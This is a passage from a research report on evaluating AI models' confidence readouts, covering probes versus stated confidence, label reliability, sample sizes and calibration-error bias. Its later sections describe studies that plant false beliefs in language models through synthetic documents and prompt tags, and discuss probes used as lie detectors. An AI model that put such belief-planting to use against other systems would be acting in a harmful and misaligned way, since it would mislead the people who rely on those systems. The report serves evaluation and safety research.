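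The low accuracy on yes/no questions is harder to interpret. GPT-5.4 scored about 50% on advances from before its cutoff and 49% on later ones, so having possibly read the answers did not help. Perhaps models rarely remember the finding of a single paper. Some of the labels are also doubtful. For example, one paper describes compounds that act on an opioid receptor in an unusual way and strengthen pain relief in mice. An altered question asks whether a method will show the same action without strengthening pain relief. GPT-5.4 answered "yes", and the evaluators marked this wrong because the paper reported the opposite. But the paper covers only particular compounds, so it can't rule out that another laboratory found one that acts the same way without strengthening pain relief. Human reviewers approved 94% of a sample of the yes/no questions, so such cases may be uncommon.

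In a separate study of 100 AI advances, people answered 73% of the yes/no questions correctly and GPT-4o answered 52.5% correctly, using the same search results. The questions are evidently answerable to some extent, although the people took part after many of the advances had happened and may have recognised some of them. GPT-4o is also much older than the best current models.

### A trained readout on biological hypotheses

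The closest comparison to a test of internal and stated confidence comes from biology. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models a hypothesis and up to 16 related experimental results, then asked for the probability that a withheld experiment supports the hypothesis. A hypothesis might be that a drug reduces the activity of a gene in a particular line of cancer cells. The test has 2,000 cases for each of three types of data: drug responses, experiments that disable genes, and genetic associations in human populations.

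Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the hypotheses reasonably well, with AUROCs of 0.752 and 0.737, but their Brier scores were not significantly better than the 0.25 of a constant 50% forecast. The researchers then trained two versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B on outcomes. They rewarded one for writing accurate probabilities, and in the other they replaced the output layer with a linear layer that turns the activations at the last token into a single number. The version with the linear layer had the best AUROC (0.820) and Brier score (0.177) of any model. The written probabilities were better calibrated, with an error of 0.032 on a measure similar to ECE, compared with 0.066 for the linear layer.

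This is the opposite of the result for Eternis's forecasting model, whose probe was better calibrated but no better at ranking. It suggests that a probe's calibration advantage can disappear once the model has also learned from outcomes to state accurate probabilities. But Igoe and colleagues present the linear version as a further-trained model, not a probe of a frozen one, so its better ranking does not show what the original activations contained. Their design also does not ensure that the results came after the models' training cutoffs.

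The researchers describe the untrained models as underconfident because the probabilities they gave were too low, although a low probability on a yes/no question can mean overconfidence in "no". Part of this error came from the answer key, because the researchers selected cases so that exactly half of the hypotheses were true, whereas a biologist might reasonably expect most drugs to have no effect on most genes. Telling the models to start from 50% modestly improved their calibration but worsened their ranking.

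### From a claim to a question

These tests use results that already exist. To record confidence before anyone knows the answer, an evaluator has to turn a research claim into a question that can be resolved. For example, Sarfati and colleagues claim that a model's activations contain a better estimate of its accuracy than its stated confidence does. One possible question is whether a probe on the original Qwen3-8B will have an AUROC at least 0.05 higher than the model's stated confidence does on the 302 OpenForesight test questions. Each choice of model, metric, margin and test set makes the question easier to settle but leaves out part of the original claim.

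| Part of the question | Possible choice | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | One probe, selected on validation questions, against stated confidence from the same rollouts | Other models, and other baselines such as token probabilities |
| Dataset | The 302 test questions, with ten rollouts each | Questions from other sources |
| Metric | AUROC over all rollouts | Calibration, and ranking among answers to the same question |
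| Margin | At least 0.05 | Smaller but real improvements |
| Date | Results by 30 June 2027 | Later evidence |
| Judge | A named group that did not build the probe, using code fixed in advance | Results from other reasonable ways to run the test |

The question also leaves out the interesting part of the claim, that the model has an estimate of its own accuracy. It could resolve "yes" just because the probe recognises easy questions. It could also resolve "no" when the general claim is true, if the margin is too strict or the model too small. Someone could reasonably be 80% confident in the claim but only 50% confident that this question will resolve "yes". A model's confidence readout could differ in the same way, so the evaluator should record it for the exact question rather than the claim behind it.

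The evaluator must also decide what happens if nobody runs the experiment. If the question asks whether someone will publish a positive result by the deadline, its probability is

$$P(\text{yes}) = P(\text{run}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{run}) \times P(\text{published} \mid \text{success}),$$

where each event must happen before the deadline. Suppose there is a 20% chance that anyone runs the experiment, a 70% chance that it succeeds if they do, and a 90% chance that they publish a success in time. The correct forecast is then about 13%, even though the method would probably work. Many of CUSP's yes/no questions have this form, because they ask whether a method will show a certain result by a certain month. A model can be right to think that a finding is plausible and also right to answer "no". To measure confidence in the finding alone, the evaluator can cancel the question if nobody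 runs the experiment.

### What a published result records

A published result is one team's account of its own experiment and can be wrong, so it is a less reliable answer key than the court records in the first section's example, which settle whether the hearing was held. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) includes a set of studies whose original data other researchers analysed again. These researchers reached the original conclusion in 83% of the studies, but recovered the size of the effect to within 0.05 standard deviations in only 28%.

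The remaining 17% are not necessarily errors in the papers, because the second analysis can also be wrong. But even random errors in the labels can distort a test of confidence. If a claim is true with probability $p$ and its label is wrong with probability $e$, the label will be "true" with probability

$$p(1-e) + (1-p)e.$$

With $p = 0.9$ and $e = 0.17$, this is 0.76, so a perfectly calibrated readout would appear overconfident by 14 percentage points. Ranking would also look worse. If half the claims were true, a readout with a real AUROC of 0.80 would score about 0.70.

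Converting papers into questions introduces further errors, though careful checking can remove most of them. Wen and colleagues used a language model to extract results, and it sometimes treated higher values as better on measures where lower values are better. In four successive rounds of human checks, the share of mislabelled pairs fell from 11% to 2.5%. At that error rate, if 90% of a set of claims were true, 88% would still be labelled "true".

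Selective publication has a more systematic effect. Suppose that 30% of the new methods in a field beat the standard one, and that researchers publish 80% of the successes and 20% of the failures. (These rates are only for illustration.) The share of successes among published results is then

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.2} = 0.63.$$

A readout that correctly gives each method a 30% chance of success would look much too underconfident when scored against published papers. A probe trained on published results would learn to give 63% and would seem well calibrated on a test set from the same journals. If the model's stated confidence had no such training, the probe would beat it, but this advantage would disappear on new experiments. Ranking is a safer basis for comparison because, if publication depends only on whether the method succeeded, it does not change AUROC,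 which compares successes with failures regardless of how many there are of each.

Models may also learn this bias from the papers in their training data. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) proposes testing this by having models estimate the chance of success for 200 to 500 completed clinical trials, using only the information available when each trial began. The paper predicts that models will be too optimistic about the trials that failed, but it does not report running the test.

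Authors also choose what to compare. Wen and colleagues take each pair of methods from a single paper, which keeps the experimental conditions similar. The label therefore records which method won on benchmarks that the paper's authors selected, often to promote one of the two methods. A method that wins on four of a paper's five benchmarks might lose on five others.

A result may become public before its paper is published. Wu and colleagues searched several databases, including preprint servers, for the earliest date associated with each journal article. This search finds most preprints but misses results that researchers shared in a conference talk or blog post. News events rarely have this problem, because nobody can report the outcome of a hearing before it takes place.

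### Replications and new experiments

A replication, in which another team repeats a study with new data, is usually better evidence that a finding is true. But few findings have one, and both the original and the replication may be in the training data. In *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025) used 14 studies that had been repeated, nine of them successfully. They asked four models to answer as the participants would, and checked whether the simulated answers supported the original finding.

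The best model had an F1 score of 77%. F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives that the model finds. If a successful replication counts as positive, predicting success for every study would be right 9 times out of 14 and find all nine successful replications, giving an F1 of 78%, slightly higher than the best model's score.

Preregistration, where researchers publish their plan before collecting data, limits their freedom to choose a favourable comparison afterwards. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues gathered 70 preregistered survey experiments with 476 effects for *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. GPT-4 simulated the responses of representative samples of Americans. Its predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, and it did at least as well as human forecasters. Bickley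 describes a later version of the study, published in *Nature*, as a warning as well as a success. In that version, correlations remained high for experiments not yet public at the training cutoff, but the predicted effects were too large. A correlation also does not show how confident the model should be in any single prediction.

Evaluators can avoid both leakage and selective publication by having someone run the experiments. Wen and colleagues did this on a small scale with 35 unpublished ideas for prompting language models, about half of them from an AI system. Researchers had implemented every idea for an earlier study, spending an average of 103 hours on each. The fine-tuned system got 21 of the 33 resulting labelled pairs right, or 63.6%, compared with 77% on published papers. A lower score would be expected if published results are easier to predict, but 33 pairs are too few to confirm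 a difference.

Large screening experiments are a compromise. The drug-response data that Igoe and colleagues used include results for many combinations of drug, gene and cell line, whether or not anyone found those results interesting.

| Source of the label | What the label records | Main weakness | Size in the studies above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | What the authors reported | Selective publication and favourable comparisons | 405 questions (Sehwag and colleagues), 1,585 pairs (Wen and colleagues) |
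| Replication | Whether a second team found the effect again | Few cases, often already public | 14 studies (Saynova and colleagues) |
| Screening data | Every combination measured | Covers only routine, repeatable measurements | 6,000 test cases, including some from published associations (Igoe and colleagues) |
| Experiment run for the test | The outcome of a comparison fixed in advance | About 110 hours of work per label | 33 pairs (Wen and colleagues) |

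Even labels from publications can be expensive. SciPredict cost $336,000 and took 7,380 hours of expert work, or about $830 and 18 hours per question. For a test of confidence readouts on AI research, a few dozen new experiments would provide the most trustworthy labels, and published results could supply the many more labels needed to train a probe. The probe's probabilities would then need to be recalibrated on new experiments, because successes are overrepresented in published papers.

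### Which research claims resolve

Forecasting platforms offer few questions about research findings. Only one of KalshiBench's 300 questions is about science and technology. In a ForecastBench table reproduced in 2025, 259 of 6,402 questions (4%) are in that category. The category can also include questions about technology products or space launches, so the share about research findings may be smaller.

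Claims are easiest to resolve when someone will measure the outcome anyway. CUSP has a separate set of prospective questions, including one about OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark for AI agents that operate computers. The question, posed in April 2026 when the best score was 79.6%, was when a system would reach 83%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4% in May, earlier than any of the tested models had predicted. Resolving the question required no special experiment because developers regularly publish their scores on this benchmark.

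The source that settles a question must still be available when the question resolves. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) takes its outcomes from leaderboards on the website Papers with Code, whose records the researchers copied shortly before the site shut down. A prospective question that relied on that site alone could no longer resolve, so the criteria should name a second source.

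Many claims that guide research, such as that an approach is promising, a problem is important or an argument is sound, do not describe a measurement, which makes them hard to check against later findings. CUSP's open-ended questions, for example, ask models to propose a way of solving a scientific problem, and a language model grades each proposal from 0 to 10 on several criteria. GPT-5.4's proposals averaged 3.3 for how closely they matched the method that succeeded, but the models' average scores for feasibility ranged from 4.8 to 6.0. A poor match shows only that the proposal differed from what the scientists did. The proposal might also have worked, but in most cases nobody will ever try it.

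An evaluator can replace a judgement about a research approach with a count, such as how often other papers cite it within three years. But citations also depend on fashion, the authors' reputation and how easy the method is to use. A panel of experts could vote on whether an argument is sound, but the vote would measure their opinion, which may be the consensus that a confidence readout should be able to differ from.

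A single report often contains claims of both kinds. Suppose an AI system reports that a new training method improves accuracy by two points because it makes the model represent uncertainty better. Another team can check the two-point improvement by repeating the experiment, but the explanation can be resolved only if someone finds an experiment whose result would differ depending on whether it or a rival explanation is correct. Until then, an evaluator can score the system's confidence in the improvement but not its confidence in the explanation.

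## How many resolved questions a test needs, and how to get more

### Testing a stated 80%

Suppose an AI system reports many results like that two-point improvement and states a confidence of 80% in each. If only 70% of them hold up, an evaluator needs enough resolved claims to notice. The usual calculation accepts a 5% chance of rejecting an 80% that is in fact accurate, and asks for an 80% chance (called the power of the test) of detecting a true accuracy of 70%. For independent answers, the number required is

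$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0-p_1}\right)^2,$$

where $p_0$ is the stated 0.8, $p_1$ is the true accuracy, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to the two risks.

| True accuracy when the model states 80% | Independent answers needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | 36 |
| 70% | 137 |
| 75% | 528 |
| 78% | about 3,200 |

A model that gets 14 of 20 questions right has an observed accuracy of 70%, but the 95% margin of error is about 20 points, so its true accuracy could be anywhere from 50% to 90%.

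These numbers apply to a single confidence level. If a model states about 80% confidence on a tenth of its answers, the evaluator needs about 1,370 resolved questions to collect 137 such answers.

A comparison of two readouts can need far fewer resolved questions if the evaluator resolves the ones on which the readouts disagree most. Where the model's stated confidence is 0.8 and a probe gives 0.5, about 20 answers are enough to tell a true accuracy of 50% from one of 80%. The selection doesn't use the outcomes, so it doesn't bias the comparison toward either readout, but the conclusion applies only to cases of strong disagreement.

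Differences in ranking also take many questions to detect. For GLM-4.5-Air, Sarfati and colleagues estimated the probe's lead in AUROC at 0.110, plus or minus about 0.04. If the true lead were 0.05, a test with the same precision would give a statistically significant result only about 70% of the time. Detecting a lead of 0.02 with 80% power would take about eight times as many questions as they used.

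### Why calibration error comes out too high

Small samples make accuracy uncertain, but they also push the expected calibration error (ECE) in one direction. The ECE averages absolute gaps, so chance deviations above and below the diagonal add up instead of cancelling. Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*, work out the size of this bias for medical prediction models. If the true gap at some confidence level is $e$ and its estimate has a standard error of $\sigma$, the expected absolute value of the estimate is

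$$\sigma\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;e^{-e^2/2\sigma^2} + e\left[2\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{e}{\sigma}\right)-1\right],$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a perfectly calibrated readout, the true gap is zero and the expression reduces to $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.8 standard errors.

Consider a perfectly calibrated forecaster with 300 answers, spread evenly over ten bins. The standard error in a bin of 30 is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/30}$, which is 0.09 for a confidence of 50% and 0.04 for 5% or 95%. The average over the ten bins is 0.072, so the forecaster's expected ECE is about 0.8 × 0.072, or 0.06. This value acts as a noise floor. If the forecaster is not perfect, the bias shrinks as the true gap grows:

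| True gap in every bin | Expected ECE with ten bins of 30 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.058 |
| 0.02 | 0.060 |
| 0.05 | 0.071 |
| 0.10 | 0.106 |
| 0.20 | 0.200 |

The bias is therefore largest for the better-calibrated readout, which makes the difference between two readouts look smaller than it is. If one readout has a true gap of 0 and the other has a true gap of 0.10, their measured ECEs differ by only about 0.05 on average.

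Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, found the same pattern in simulations based on image classifiers. They used the square root of the average squared gap rather than the average absolute gap. Detecting a calibration error of 2% took more than 10,000 samples, and with fewer than 500, only errors above 10% were reliably detectable. The bias also affected which of three recalibration methods they chose for each of ten classifiers. They chose the best method for only three classifiers when they used the standard binned error, and for seven when they used a less biased estimator.

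For $N$ independent answers spread evenly over $B$ bins, the floor for the ECE is approximately $0.316\sqrt{B/N}$. As described in the first section, Ghosh and colleagues measured a probe's ECE on 842 questions as 0.050 with 15 bins and 0.034 with 10. The formula gives floors of 0.042 and 0.034, so much of the drop may reflect the change in noise. Their comparison of the probe with stated confidence also seems uneven, because the stated numbers clustered near 28% and so occupied few bins, which lowers the floor.

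Using very few bins can hide miscalibration, because overconfidence and underconfidence within a wide bin can cancel out. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, recalibrated an image classifier and measured its calibration error on 25,000 images. With 15 bins the error seemed to be about 0.02, but with finer bins they found that it was at least twice that. In principle, a badly miscalibrated model could have a binned error of zero.

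Several corrections are available. Roelofs and colleagues recommend bins with equal numbers of answers, because some equal-width bins can be nearly empty. A debiased estimator from weather forecasting estimates the noise in each bin and subtracts it. Kumar and colleagues prove that the sample size it needs grows with the square root of the number of bins, while the sample size for the usual estimator grows in proportion to the number of bins. Sadatsafavi and colleagues search for the true error that would produce the observed one on average. In the example with bins of 30, an observed ECE of 0.065 corresponds to a true gap of about 0.036, and any observed ECE below 0.058 corresponds to zero. *V-ECE* (2026) proposes an estimator that uses held-out data and tends to underestimate the error, so reporting it next to the usual ECE would give a rough range.

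An evaluator can also find the floor for a particular study by simulation, without assuming evenly filled bins. They keep the readout's confidence values, draw each outcome at random with probability equal to its confidence value, compute the ECE, and repeat this many times. The mean of these ECEs is what a perfectly calibrated readout with those confidence values would get on average.

### Ten answers to one question

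All this assumes independent answers, but several rollouts of one question tend to be right or wrong together. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the correctness of two rollouts of the same question. With $m$ rollouts per question and $N$ rollouts in total, the equivalent number of independent answers is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

Sarfati and colleagues tested EF-8B with ten rollouts on each of 302 questions. They do not report $\rho$, the correlation in correctness between rollouts on the same question. The model's overall accuracy was about 37%. If $\rho$ were 0.8, a second rollout on a question would be correct 87% of the time when the first was correct and 7% of the time when the first was wrong. The 3,020 rollouts would then count as about 370 independent answers.

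| Correlation within a question | Equivalent independent answers | ECE floor with ten even bins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,020 | 0.018 |
| 0.3 | 816 | 0.035 |
| 0.5 | 549 | 0.043 |
| 0.8 | 368 | 0.052 |
| 1 | 302 | 0.058 |

(For calibration, the relevant correlation is the one that remains after accounting for the readout's confidence, which is somewhat lower if the readout recognises hard questions.)

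The EF-8B probe had an ECE of 0.044. With a correlation of 0.5 or more, a perfectly calibrated probe would be expected to score about the same or worse. The test therefore cannot show whether the probe is close to perfectly calibrated or has a true error of a few points. The stated confidence had an ECE of 0.093, which is about three standard deviations above the floor even with a correlation of 0.8, so its miscalibration is unlikely to be due to chance. The stated confidence of the two GLM models had ECEs of 0.287 and 0.255, far above any plausible floor.

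However many rollouts the evaluator samples, one question never counts as more than $1/\rho$ independent answers, which is 1.25 if the correlation $\rho$ is 0.8. After the first few rollouts, the money is better spent on new questions. Extra rollouts still help test whether a readout can distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question.

An evaluator can get reliable margins of error by resampling whole questions, as Sarfati and colleagues do for most of their intervals. The evaluator draws as many questions as the test contains, with replacement, includes all rollouts of each question drawn, and recomputes the difference between the two readouts. For their mathematics experiment, Sarfati and colleagues repeated this 2,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval. They give no such interval for the comparison of 0.044 with 0.093.

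In one place they also treat rollouts as independent, giving EF-8B's accuracy a standard error of 0.9 percentage points based on 2,960 rollouts. If rollouts on the same question have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error for accuracy on new questions would be about 2.5 points. Using the smaller figure is less of a problem here because they are comparing sampling temperatures on the same questions.

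### Outcomes with a shared cause

Different questions can also depend on one event. In an appendix, Paleka and colleagues give the example of a hidden coin that affects a long series of other coins. If the hidden coin lands heads, each of the others has a 2/3 chance of heads, and if it lands tails, each has a 1/3 chance. A forecaster who doesn't know the hidden result should give every coin a 50% chance of heads. But about two thirds or one third of the coins will land heads, so this forecaster will look badly miscalibrated.

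The correlation between any two of these coins is only 1/9. By the formula above, a hundred of them count as about eight independent coins, and adding more can never raise that count above nine. A weak correlation across a whole test can therefore reduce the effective sample size more than a strong one within small groups of rollouts.

A surprising election distorts a comparison of two readouts on the same answers less than it distorts either readout's score alone, because it affects both scores, but the effects do not cancel completely. If the model states 0.8 where the probe gives 0.6, an event that makes most of the model's answers come true will favour the stated numbers, even if 0.6 was the better estimate.

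One remedy is to group questions by the event behind them, such as an election or a war, and resample whole groups. Someone must identify the groups, and some causes are easy to miss. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods. The date from which the model forecasts must move as well, so that one election with an unknown result does not affect every period.

Resampling by period works only with enough periods. The OpenForesight test questions cover four months, and four months drawn with replacement give only 35 different combinations, too few for a reliable interval. With so few periods, reporting the difference between the readouts for each month is more informative. A probe's lead is more convincing if it appears in all four months than if it comes entirely from one.

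### Questions from the news

The fastest way to get more questions is to have a language model write them from news articles. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2025) used this method alongside questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold. The platforms provided just over 500 questions for three and a half months of 2024, and 242 of them passed the researchers' checks. News articles provided 2,621 questions for about seven weeks.

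The platforms have many more questions than this, but a lot of them are useless for a test, such as a Manifold question about whether its author will lift weights today. In every month of late 2024 that *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* examined, more than half of Manifold's resolved questions had fewer than 12 forecasters. Removing questions with few forecasters also removes some good ones, especially those that resolve too quickly to attract many people.

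Questions generated from news take little effort to produce, but they can contain shortcuts that give away the answers, and their labels are less reliable. In the consistency study, the automated labels had an error rate below 5%. Even a 5% error rate would make perfectly calibrated answers at 90% confidence look only 86% accurate. With about 480 such answers, the test would probably show significant miscalibration caused entirely by labeling errors. Adding questions doesn't reduce this error, so a large test also needs people to check a sample of the labels.

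Questions about the same article or event can also provide less information than the same number of unrelated questions. OpenForesight's question writer produced up to three questions per article, and several outlets may have covered the same event. An evaluator should therefore resample by article or event.

### Models trained on older text

An evaluator can also use a model whose training text ends much earlier, so that many later findings can serve as questions immediately. For example, a model trained only on text from before 2015 could be tested on a decade of later clinical trials and replications. The evaluator would also have enough resolved questions to train a probe on those from earlier years and test it on those from later years.

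The closest evidence is the neuroscience study in the previous section. The smallest of the models that Luo and colleagues trained on older papers matched the human experts, so a dated model does not have to be large to perform well on a narrow task. But the study measured perplexity, and there seem to be no published tests of probes and stated confidence on such models.

The main drawback is that evaluators must train the model from scratch on text with reliable dates. Web pages are a poor source because their owners update them, as El Lahib and colleagues showed in their search tests. The training text would have to come from books, journals and archived newspapers. That leaves much less text, and a model trained on it may be too weak to state meaningful probabilities. Hindsight can also enter through the questions, since an evaluator who writes them today will tend to ask about findings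 that turned out to be important.

Zhang and Stadie reject this approach for their purpose, which was to measure how much leakage had improved a current model's score. A clean reference model would need a training cutoff before every question in the test, which would make it too outdated to stand in for the current model. This objection is weaker if the goal is to learn whether probes ever add information, because the older model is then the one being tested.

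An older open model is a cheaper alternative. The Qwen3 weights came out in April 2025 and have not changed, so by October 2026 they could be tested on eighteen months of later events, and that period grows each month. Such a model also has fewer problems with its size and training text than one built from archives. However, it can be tested on only months of later research findings, rather than decades.

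### Experiments run for the test

New experiments avoid leakage but take more work than any other source of resolved questions. Each label for the unpublished AI research ideas that Wen and colleagues used took about 110 hours. At that rate, the 137 answers needed to tell 70% from 80% would take about 15,000 hours, or more than seven years of full-time work for one person. Selecting claims on which the probe and the stated confidence strongly disagree would reduce this to about 20 experiments and 2,200 hours, or roughly one year.

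That is still a lot for a single comparison at one confidence level. AI systems may reduce the work, since Goodfire's Silico platform has already run the experiments of Sarfati and colleagues with human feedback. But if the same model proposes a claim, runs the experiment and judges the result, its mistakes may be correlated. A separate group should at least write the success criterion and check the code.

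Large batches of experiments that each take little compute are more practical. An evaluator could have a model predict how hundreds of small changes to a training run will affect accuracy, then test them all. Many of the results would share a dataset or base model, so the evaluator would have to group them, as with questions about one election.

### Registers of predictions

A standing register would record a model's answers and confidence readouts as the model produces them, and score them once the outcomes are known. ForecastBench already keeps dated forecasts, and Zhang and Stadie used its archive as evidence that could not contain leaked outcomes. A register for testing internal readouts would also need the full text of each response and the exact version of the model and probe.

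Predictions are easy to record, but collecting enough outcomes takes time. If 100 questions resolve each month and the model states about 80% confidence on a tenth of them, collecting 137 answers at that level takes about 14 months. By then the model will probably be out of date. A register is more useful if it records many models' predictions on the same questions, because each new outcome then adds to the evidence on all of them.

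A test could also use questions that resolve far in the future, such as the 900 in the consistency study that resolve by or in 2028. Recording readouts on them now would take very little work, though nobody could score most of them for years.

### Checks that need no outcomes

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues wrote those long-range questions for a test that can be run immediately. It checks whether a forecaster's probabilities for related questions are logically consistent, which doesn't depend on how the questions resolve. For example, the probabilities of an event and its negation must add up to one. The probability that a bill passes both houses must equal the probability that it passes the first, multiplied by the probability that it passes the second given that it passes the first.

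The researchers measure a violation by the profit that someone could guarantee by betting against the inconsistent probabilities. For an event with forecast $p$ and its negation with forecast $q$, this is

$$V = -2\ln\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)} + \sqrt{(1-p)q}\right).$$

The inconsistency score is zero when $p+q=1$ and about 0.01, the threshold for failing the check, when the forecasts are 0.5 and 0.6. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the better reasoning models at the time, failed more than half of the negation checks.

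To find out whether consistency predicts accuracy, the researchers compared violations with Brier scores for a dozen or so combinations of model and prompt. The results depended heavily on the check and the questions:

| Check | Correlation with Brier score, platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
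| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Part of the correlation may arise because stronger models do better at both tasks. The models' error rates on a general knowledge test also correlated with their Brier scores on the two sets, at 0.55 and 0.38. The correlation of 0.92 is likely to be lower in a new sample, because it comes from so few forecasters and was the best of ten checks.

A forecaster can be consistent without being accurate. One who answers 50% to everything passes the negation and paraphrase checks perfectly. The researchers also built a forecaster that adjusts its probabilities to remove inconsistencies. The adjustment made it more consistent on the checks used to make it, but did not reliably improve its accuracy.

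These checks can still reveal faults in a probe. Suppose a probe's readings imply a 70% chance that a finding will replicate and a 60% chance that it won't. These add up to 130%, so an evaluator can tell without running a replication that at least one of them is wrong by 15 points or more. If they had been 70% and 30%, both could still be wrong by 40 points. An evaluator could therefore use the checks to discard bad readouts before spending money on outcomes, but not to choose the most accurate of those that remain.

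### From older and smaller models to current ones

The easiest tests to run use small or old models, so their value depends on whether the results apply to larger or newer ones. The method might transfer, or the finding that internal readouts add information to stated confidence, but a probe's weights do not, because they fit only one model's activations.

The direct evidence covers only a few models. Sarfati and colleagues found that probes ranked forecasts better than stated confidence did, but only for the two models without forecasting training. A newer model that has learned to state accurate probabilities might not show that advantage. Larger models may also represent their uncertainty differently. To support a claim about current systems, an evaluator would need to repeat the test on models of several sizes and generations and see whether the probe's advantage changes. Even then, a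 trend across small models might not hold for larger ones.

Testing the newest open models directly runs into a different problem, because each later training cutoff removes questions from the set. For the 302 OpenForesight test questions, the loss is rapid:

| Model's training cutoff | Questions left | ECE floor, one answer per question and ten even bins |
|---|---|---|
| End of April 2025 | 302 | 0.058 |
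| End of May 2025 | 208 | 0.069 |
| End of June 2025 | 123 | 0.090 |
| End of July 2025 | 47 | 0.146 |
| End of August 2025 | 0 | – |

With 47 questions, even a perfectly calibrated readout would seem to be off by almost 15 percentage points on average. The evaluator could use fewer bins, but that would measure calibration more crudely.

Paleka and colleagues found that the period available for backtests was shrinking, because cutoffs were moving closer to release dates and new models were replacing old ones sooner. The questions that still fit in this period are about the near future, and success on them may not carry over to longer forecasts. If developers update their models continuously, backtests might become impossible, leaving only prospective tests.

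A question set also becomes a less reliable test when researchers reuse it to choose among probes, as with EF-8B, even if the model's cutoff has not changed. An evaluator can limit this by leaving the most recent months of questions unused until the probe and the analysis are final, then scoring them once.

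## What outcomes leave untested: belief and transfer to other questions

An outcome test only compares confidence readings with results, however many questions resolve. Suppose a probe on a second model's activations gave the same confidence readings for the first model's answers as a probe on the first model's activations. Both probes would get the same Brier score, ECE and AUROC, even though the second cannot be reading the first model's beliefs. Outcomes can therefore show that a readout predicts correctness, but not that it reflects what the model believes or acts on.

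An accurate readout of a model's belief can also score badly. If the model firmly expects a hearing to take place in the wrong court, the readout gives high confidence to a wrong answer. The difference between reading beliefs and predicting which answers are right matters to someone checking whether a model misreports what it holds to be true, but not to someone who only wants to know which forecasts to rely on. Sarfati and colleagues make a claim about misreporting when they call their probe a "lie detector", and no number of resolved questions could confirm it.

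### Planting a known belief

Since nobody can look up what a model believes, one way to test a readout is to train a model to believe something and check whether the readout detects it. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) planted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. Some were absurd, such as a claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Others were plausible, including events dated after the model's training cutoff, such as a claim that in January 2025 Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS. The paper compared three methods of planting the facts: a persuasive prompt, a direct edit to the weights, and further training on 40,000 synthetic documents that treat the fact as true, mixed with ordinary web text.

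The researchers first judged belief by the model's behaviour. One false fact was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They asked the model to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, and checked which temperature its answers fitted. They also told the model that its recent training contained a falsehood, and had another model argue against the fact over four turns. Prompts and document training both got the model to use the planted facts in related tasks, but only document training produced beliefs that usually survived the challenges. Beliefs in the absurd facts often didn't survive, even with document training.

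The researchers then trained a truth probe on general knowledge and applied it to pairs of statements, one planted and one correct. For most facts planted by documents, the probe classified the planted statement as true and the correct one as false, so its output evidently depended on something in the model rather than on the state of the world. But it did the same for most facts planted by prompts, which the model often abandoned when challenged. A high reading on such a probe therefore doesn't show that the model would maintain the claim when challenged.

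A stricter probe separated most planted falsehoods from real knowledge. The researchers planted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 unplanted facts to the test. They trained probes on 59 of the 60 topics to classify the remaining one. The probes failed on the most plausible falsehoods planted by documents, including every one dated after the cutoff. The researchers caution that "distinguishability does not necessarily imply disbelief", because the synthetic documents contain more words of surprise than ordinary text, which a probe could detect.

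The facts dated after the cutoff are the closest to forecasting questions, but they are the weakest test of planting. Most of the true events were surprising, such as the fall of the Assad regime, and in the false versions, they had not happened. Many of these false versions were already plausible to the original model, so the trained model's agreement with them shows less about what the training changed.

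*Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) describes an attempt to train a single model to believe any fact placed in a special tag in its prompt. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, with each document preceded by its fact in the tag, and tested it on facts it had not seen. They counted a response as belief only if the model acted on the fact without citing the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the proportion of responses counted as belief rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000.

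To read the model's internal state, they used a Jacobian lens rather than a trained probe. The lens is a fitted linear map that translates activations from a middle layer into the words they point towards, and they measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared. When the prompt contained a false fact, these words were prominent in the original model, but in the new model they were no more prominent than with a true fact. This is some evidence that the new model did not represent the fact as false, but their absence is weaker evidence of belief than a direct sign of belief would be. The measure also doesn't give a probability.

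The exception in the behavioural tests was facts dated after the cutoff, which the model more often attributed to the prompt. The researchers' explanation is that the model had no prior knowledge of the events. Forecasting prompts usually contain news from after the cutoff, so this weakness is directly relevant to forecasting. A model might use an article's claim without believing it, and a truth probe might still classify the claim as true, as it did for the prompted facts in the earlier study.

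### Statements, readouts and behaviour

Role-play is another way to separate what a model writes from what a readout detects. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B to play historical figures and used a truth probe to score false statements that the figures would have believed. For Darwin, one was that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. They scaled the probe so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones 1. They also tested whether the model defended these statements when challenged and whether it used them in later reasoning.

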